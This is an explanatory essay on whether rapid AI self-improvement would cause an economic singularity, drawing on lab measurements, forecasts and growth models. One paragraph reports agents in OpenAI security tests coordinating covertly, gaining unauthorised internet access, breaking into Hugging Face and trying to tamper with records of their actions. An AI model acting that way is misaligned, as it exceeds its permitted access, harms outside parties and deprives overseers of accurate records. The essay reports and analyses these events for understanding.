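Suppose AI research makes software ten times as efficient in a year, then does so again in the next six months and again in the three months after that. If each tenfold gain adds 10 points to narrow ability, narrow ability rises at 10, then 20, then 40 points a year. Broad ability might benefit less each time, perhaps because it depends on data from the outside world. If it gains 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, it rises at a steady 10 points a year. An employer waiting for an AI that could run a department would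 then see nothing unusual, even though researchers at the laboratory would see an explosion.

An acceleration in AI research would probably also speed up software and mathematics, where computers can check results easily. And an AI optimizing only for its test scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

Bottlenecks within AI research could also stop an acceleration. If a training process has two equally expensive stages and AI makes only one of them free, the total cost falls by just half. Some parts of the process also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve whatever is limiting it.

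### What the laboratories report

The most direct evidence comes from companies that study their own work. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is measured in lines of code, regardless of quality. Human review of the code has also become a bottleneck.

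Claude's largest gains are on tasks with a clear score. In one test, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so it is not a good guide to how much faster the training of real models could become.

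Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

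Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 cases in which a researcher had made a poor choice, and had models suggest alternatives. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other cases, in which the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The models have become better at avoiding researchers' mistakes, but they are still much worse than researchers at their best.

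Anthropic later measured automation across all its AI research and development. It divided this work into 378 categories, weighted them by the staff time spent on each, and rated how far AI had automated them. The share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic has not published the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check them.

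In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern". It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The intern can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people direct it. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. OpenAI also published a figure of 3.1 workdays, which measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains.

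### Two research questions without a score

Independent researchers have tested agents on less well-defined work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two AI research papers that had not yet appeared, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

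Two cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Another automated system has written a paper that passed peer review, though at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. Still, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at the part of research that people still did in Anthropic's strongest results. Anthropic argues that even if people keep doing that part, each researcher can direct far more work than before. This would speed up research, but the speed-up could level off once people spent all their time choosing problems and judging results.

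### What do researchers and forecasters expect?

The AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 worried about the same limits. Eleven of the 25 mentioned computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

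Sixteen participants expressed some scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds, but only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Researchers at the leading companies were less sceptical than those at universities, and most saw a clear path to automated research. One former company researcher said this was because people inside the laboratories had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Other participants pointed out that the companies attract believers and have investors to impress. Both explanations could be true, so the companies' confidence is only modest evidence. The interviews also took place before almost all of the measurements described above.

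Some insiders are now calling for restraint, which is harder to explain as a sales pitch. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the dangers of faster progress on the same weekend the company published its figures. Pachocki, also one of Chan's co-authors, called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown by AI companies.

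AI Impacts put the question to a much larger group in its 2022 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey described an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in less than five years once AI does nearly all research and development. The median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" that the argument was broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 60% chance that, within thirty years of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, machines would be vastly better than people at all professions. This forecast is compatible with a slow takeoff.

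In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. Such a system would fully automate AI research, but it would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion.

In METR's August 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, participants estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report a median estimate of 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. At a tripled rate, a year's worth of progress would take four months.

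Those forecasts may already be too low. Fourteen months later, METR judged that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The top of that range is the tripling that both groups had considered unlikely before 2029. But the estimate covers only one company and uses a different measure, so it doesn't establish whether the forecasts were too low.

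## Would a jump in AI capability be a break in the world?

An intelligence explosion could happen on a laboratory's servers while the economy kept growing at about 2% a year. The Singularity is supposed to be an event in human history, so it requires more than a sudden gain in AI capability. Either people have to use those systems, or the systems have to affect the world on their own.

### Output held back by the slowest tasks

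The limit on a laboratory that automates only part of its research applies to any job. If AI cuts eight hours of a ten-hour job to almost nothing, a worker can finish it at most five times as fast, however good the AI becomes.

Economists call the remaining tasks weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply the idea to the whole economy. Jones's equation for research underlies many models of self-improvement. In the new model, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of one task makes total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, total output stays finite until every task is automated.

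If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output rises by this factor:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks automated | Share of the economy | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

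Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3. At that value, an AI that did all cognitive work infinitely well would enlarge the economy by less than a fifth. But the result depends heavily on σ, as the last row shows, and σ is hard to measure.

The formula also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If programmers and accountants became nurses and electricians, they would raise output in the remaining tasks too. The worker with the ten-hour job gets the full fivefold gain only because she can spend the eight hours she saves on the slow part of the next four jobs.

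Computing offers some historical support for the weak-link argument. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) estimates that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War. Economic growth did not accelerate over the same period.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. Growth has therefore come mostly from giving machines new tasks. The figure depends on how quickly automation spread, which they estimated by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". If automation actually spread half as fast as they estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6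 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without any acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes become infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

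A simplified version of the model has the same form as the equation for self-improvement, with a growth exponent of 0.95 in the first case and 2.06 in the second. With an exponent of 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2% a year, that equation reaches its singularity in about 23 years. The full model takes about 40 years because the weak links slow growth.

In the slower simulation, growth over the next 75 years is about the same whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always do 3% of them. Growth eventually explodes in the first case and falls to about 0.5% a year in the second. We therefore could not tell from decades of ordinary growth figures which future to expect.

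Jones is cautious about AI's effect on growth even though he expects its capabilities to keep growing very rapidly (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), traces much of the dispute between economists and AI researchers to how much importance they give weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones considers possible.

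### When would growth explode?

If machines did everything, no weak links would be left to hold back growth. Aghion and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of growth explosion that could follow. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output reaches a finite-time singularity, meaning it becomes infinite by a finite date.

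Fully automating the production of goods leads to a Type I explosion, provided that technology keeps improving. Machines then produce more machines, so growth no longer depends on a larger workforce. Suppose every $100 of machinery produces $40 of output a year, people invest a fifth of output in new machinery, and 5% of the machinery wears out annually. The stock of machinery grows by 3% a year. If technology also improves by 1% a year, output grows by 4%. Once better technology has doubled the output of each machine, growth is 12%, and after another doubling it is 28%. But at 1% a year, each doubling takes about seventy years, so a Type I explosion can be very slow.

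Full automation of research can lead to Type II if each new idea makes further ideas easier to find. Partial automation can be enough when tasks can replace one another more easily, with σ equal to 1. In one example, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and output becomes infinite if new ideas raise production strongly enough.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the wider literature and find that automating production raises growth more reliably than automating research. If machines can replace workers well enough to build more machines, growth rises dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. If AI automates only research, people still have to make and install what it invents, so growth may not rise much.

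They also argue that full automation will probably come eventually if machines that can do all work can be built, however expensive they are. Wages rise as the economy grows, so even a very expensive robot will one day be cheaper than a worker, though this argument doesn't show when.

Limited natural resources would probably prevent infinite output but not very fast growth. In Trammell and Korinek's model, the long-run growth rate equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to things people cannot accumulate. If technology improves by 1% a year and labour and land together receive 67% of income, the economy grows by 1.5% a year. If machines replace labour, leaving only land's 5% share, the economy grows by 20% a year, fast enough for one of Christiano's four-year doublings.

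An explosion in intelligence does not guarantee any of this. Aghion and his co-authors consider an AI whose cognitive ability becomes infinite while physical tasks remain essential. The direct effect on output may be modest, because people or machines still have to do the physical work. Output explodes only if the AI can also make physical work more productive without limit. Some of that work may already be close to natural limits. For example, the laws of thermodynamics cap the efficiency of a power plant that runs on heat, no matter how intelligent its designer is.

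### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked in data for early signs of a singularity, which he defines as economic growth above 20% a year. He thinks the main question is how easily information technology can replace other inputs, especially labour.

*Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias, gives an example in which the number of workers stays fixed, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, because capital does more and more of the work. It starts to take off when capital receives over 80% of income. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of income in American private business at 42% in 2023.

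The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of Nordhaus's six tests and adds others. Its results below are from 1 July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Strong |
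| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Not tracked |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Yes | Mild to strong |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | No | Not tracked |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends into the future and found that a singularity was at least a century away.

Stanford dropped the fourth test because it is unclear whether explosive growth would raise or lower the ratio of capital to output. If machines became much more productive, an economy would need less capital for each unit of output, so a falling ratio could also be a sign of explosive growth.

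Of the twelve indicators Stanford now tracks, two give strong evidence of a transformation, four give mild evidence and six are neutral. The researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Even the two strong results are less striking than they sound, because both continue old trends. Stanford compares recent figures with what would be normal if each trend had stopped in 2010, so a share that has simply kept rising can count as strong evidence.

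### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect gradual change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of useful applications and the adoption of those applications by people and organisations. A laboratory may invent a better model in months, but companies then have to build reliable products with it, and customers have to change how they work.

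Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought little gain by itself. Owners had to redesign their buildings around many small motors, reorganise production and retrain staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, over decades, and even more slowly where mistakes could kill people. On this view, a sudden jump in AI capability would create a backlog of possible uses before it changed daily life.

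One reply is that AI can help with its own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent can write the code that connects it to a company's systems, read the manuals and train the staff. It can also use software that companies have already installed for people. This could remove much of the technical delay, but a hospital would still need permission to let an AI prescribe drugs, and a manager might refuse to let it control a budget.

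AI can also affect people who have never adopted it. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of computer security tests that each agent was supposed to complete separately. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The break-in did not depend on Hugging Face buying anything, changing its procedures or retraining its staff.

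This is a serious exception to the normal-technology view, and it matters most for computer attacks. An attack can spread over existing networks as soon as an AI can carry it out. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up defence in the same way, but a defence only helps once an organisation installs it, and many organisations run old software that they are slow to update.

Outside digital domains, the case for delay is stronger. Chan and colleagues accept that even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress very much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time.

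### Revenue, output and productivity so far

How fast AI appears to be spreading through the economy depends heavily on the measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, with Anthropic's growing even faster. Revenue depends on how much each customer uses AI as well as on the number of customers, so it can rise sharply even when few new firms adopt the technology.

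Revenue is still a poor measure of AI's effect on the economy. Some customers may be paying for experiments that produce nothing useful. A survey of chatbot users, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that others may get far more value than they pay for. Revenue also cannot keep tripling for long unless the economy changes radically. If a company's revenue equalled 0.1% of American GDP and tripled every year, it would exceed the whole of today's GDP within seven years.

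Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer workers.

Weak links may be part of the reason. Suppose coding is 40% of the work behind a new program, and AI makes coding three times as fast while design, testing and approval take as long as before. The developers can then release only about 36% more programs. If customers have little use for more software, even that increase may bring in few new users.

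National figures are harder to interpret because building data centres can raise GDP growth before anyone becomes more productive by using AI. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from The Economist, estimates that American productivity grew by about 1.9% in 2025, just below its long-run average. It also cites the economist Jason Furman's estimate that data centres and related investment supplied roughly 90% of GDP growth in the first half of that year.

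Fortune (2026) reports a more optimistic reading from Stephen Brown of Capital Economics. He inferred that AI was already making a large contribution because output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell. He may be right about that industry, but it is where one would expect AI to help first.

### What could change suddenly

Weak links delay AI's benefits, but they can make some of its dangers arrive sooner. If a service depends on ten systems, perfecting nine leaves it limited by the tenth, while breaking any one stops it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attack could do enormous damage even if GDP were still growing at 2% a year.

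Work in a particular occupation could also disappear quickly. Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft that goes from two pilots to one, which doubles the output per pilot, and then from one to none. The last step may be no harder technically than the one before, but it eliminates the job. In the nineteenth century, employers paid a premium for "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once. Mechanical calculators ended that demand without transforming the economy. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that such changes do more harm when they happen faster, because workers have less time to retrain or move.

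A sudden gain in AI could shift power before it greatly affected economic output. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a company or government with AI vastly better than anyone else's. It could use that AI to attack rivals' computer networks or plan military operations, without waiting for millions of firms to adopt it. Courts, regulators and legislatures would still work at their usual pace, so the leader might have time to take control of the institutions meant to restrain it.

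Financial markets could move even earlier, because they respond to what people expect. If investors became convinced that incomes would soon rise explosively, they would have less reason to save and would demand higher interest rates. Governments and home buyers would then pay more to borrow years before the expected growth, even if that growth never came.
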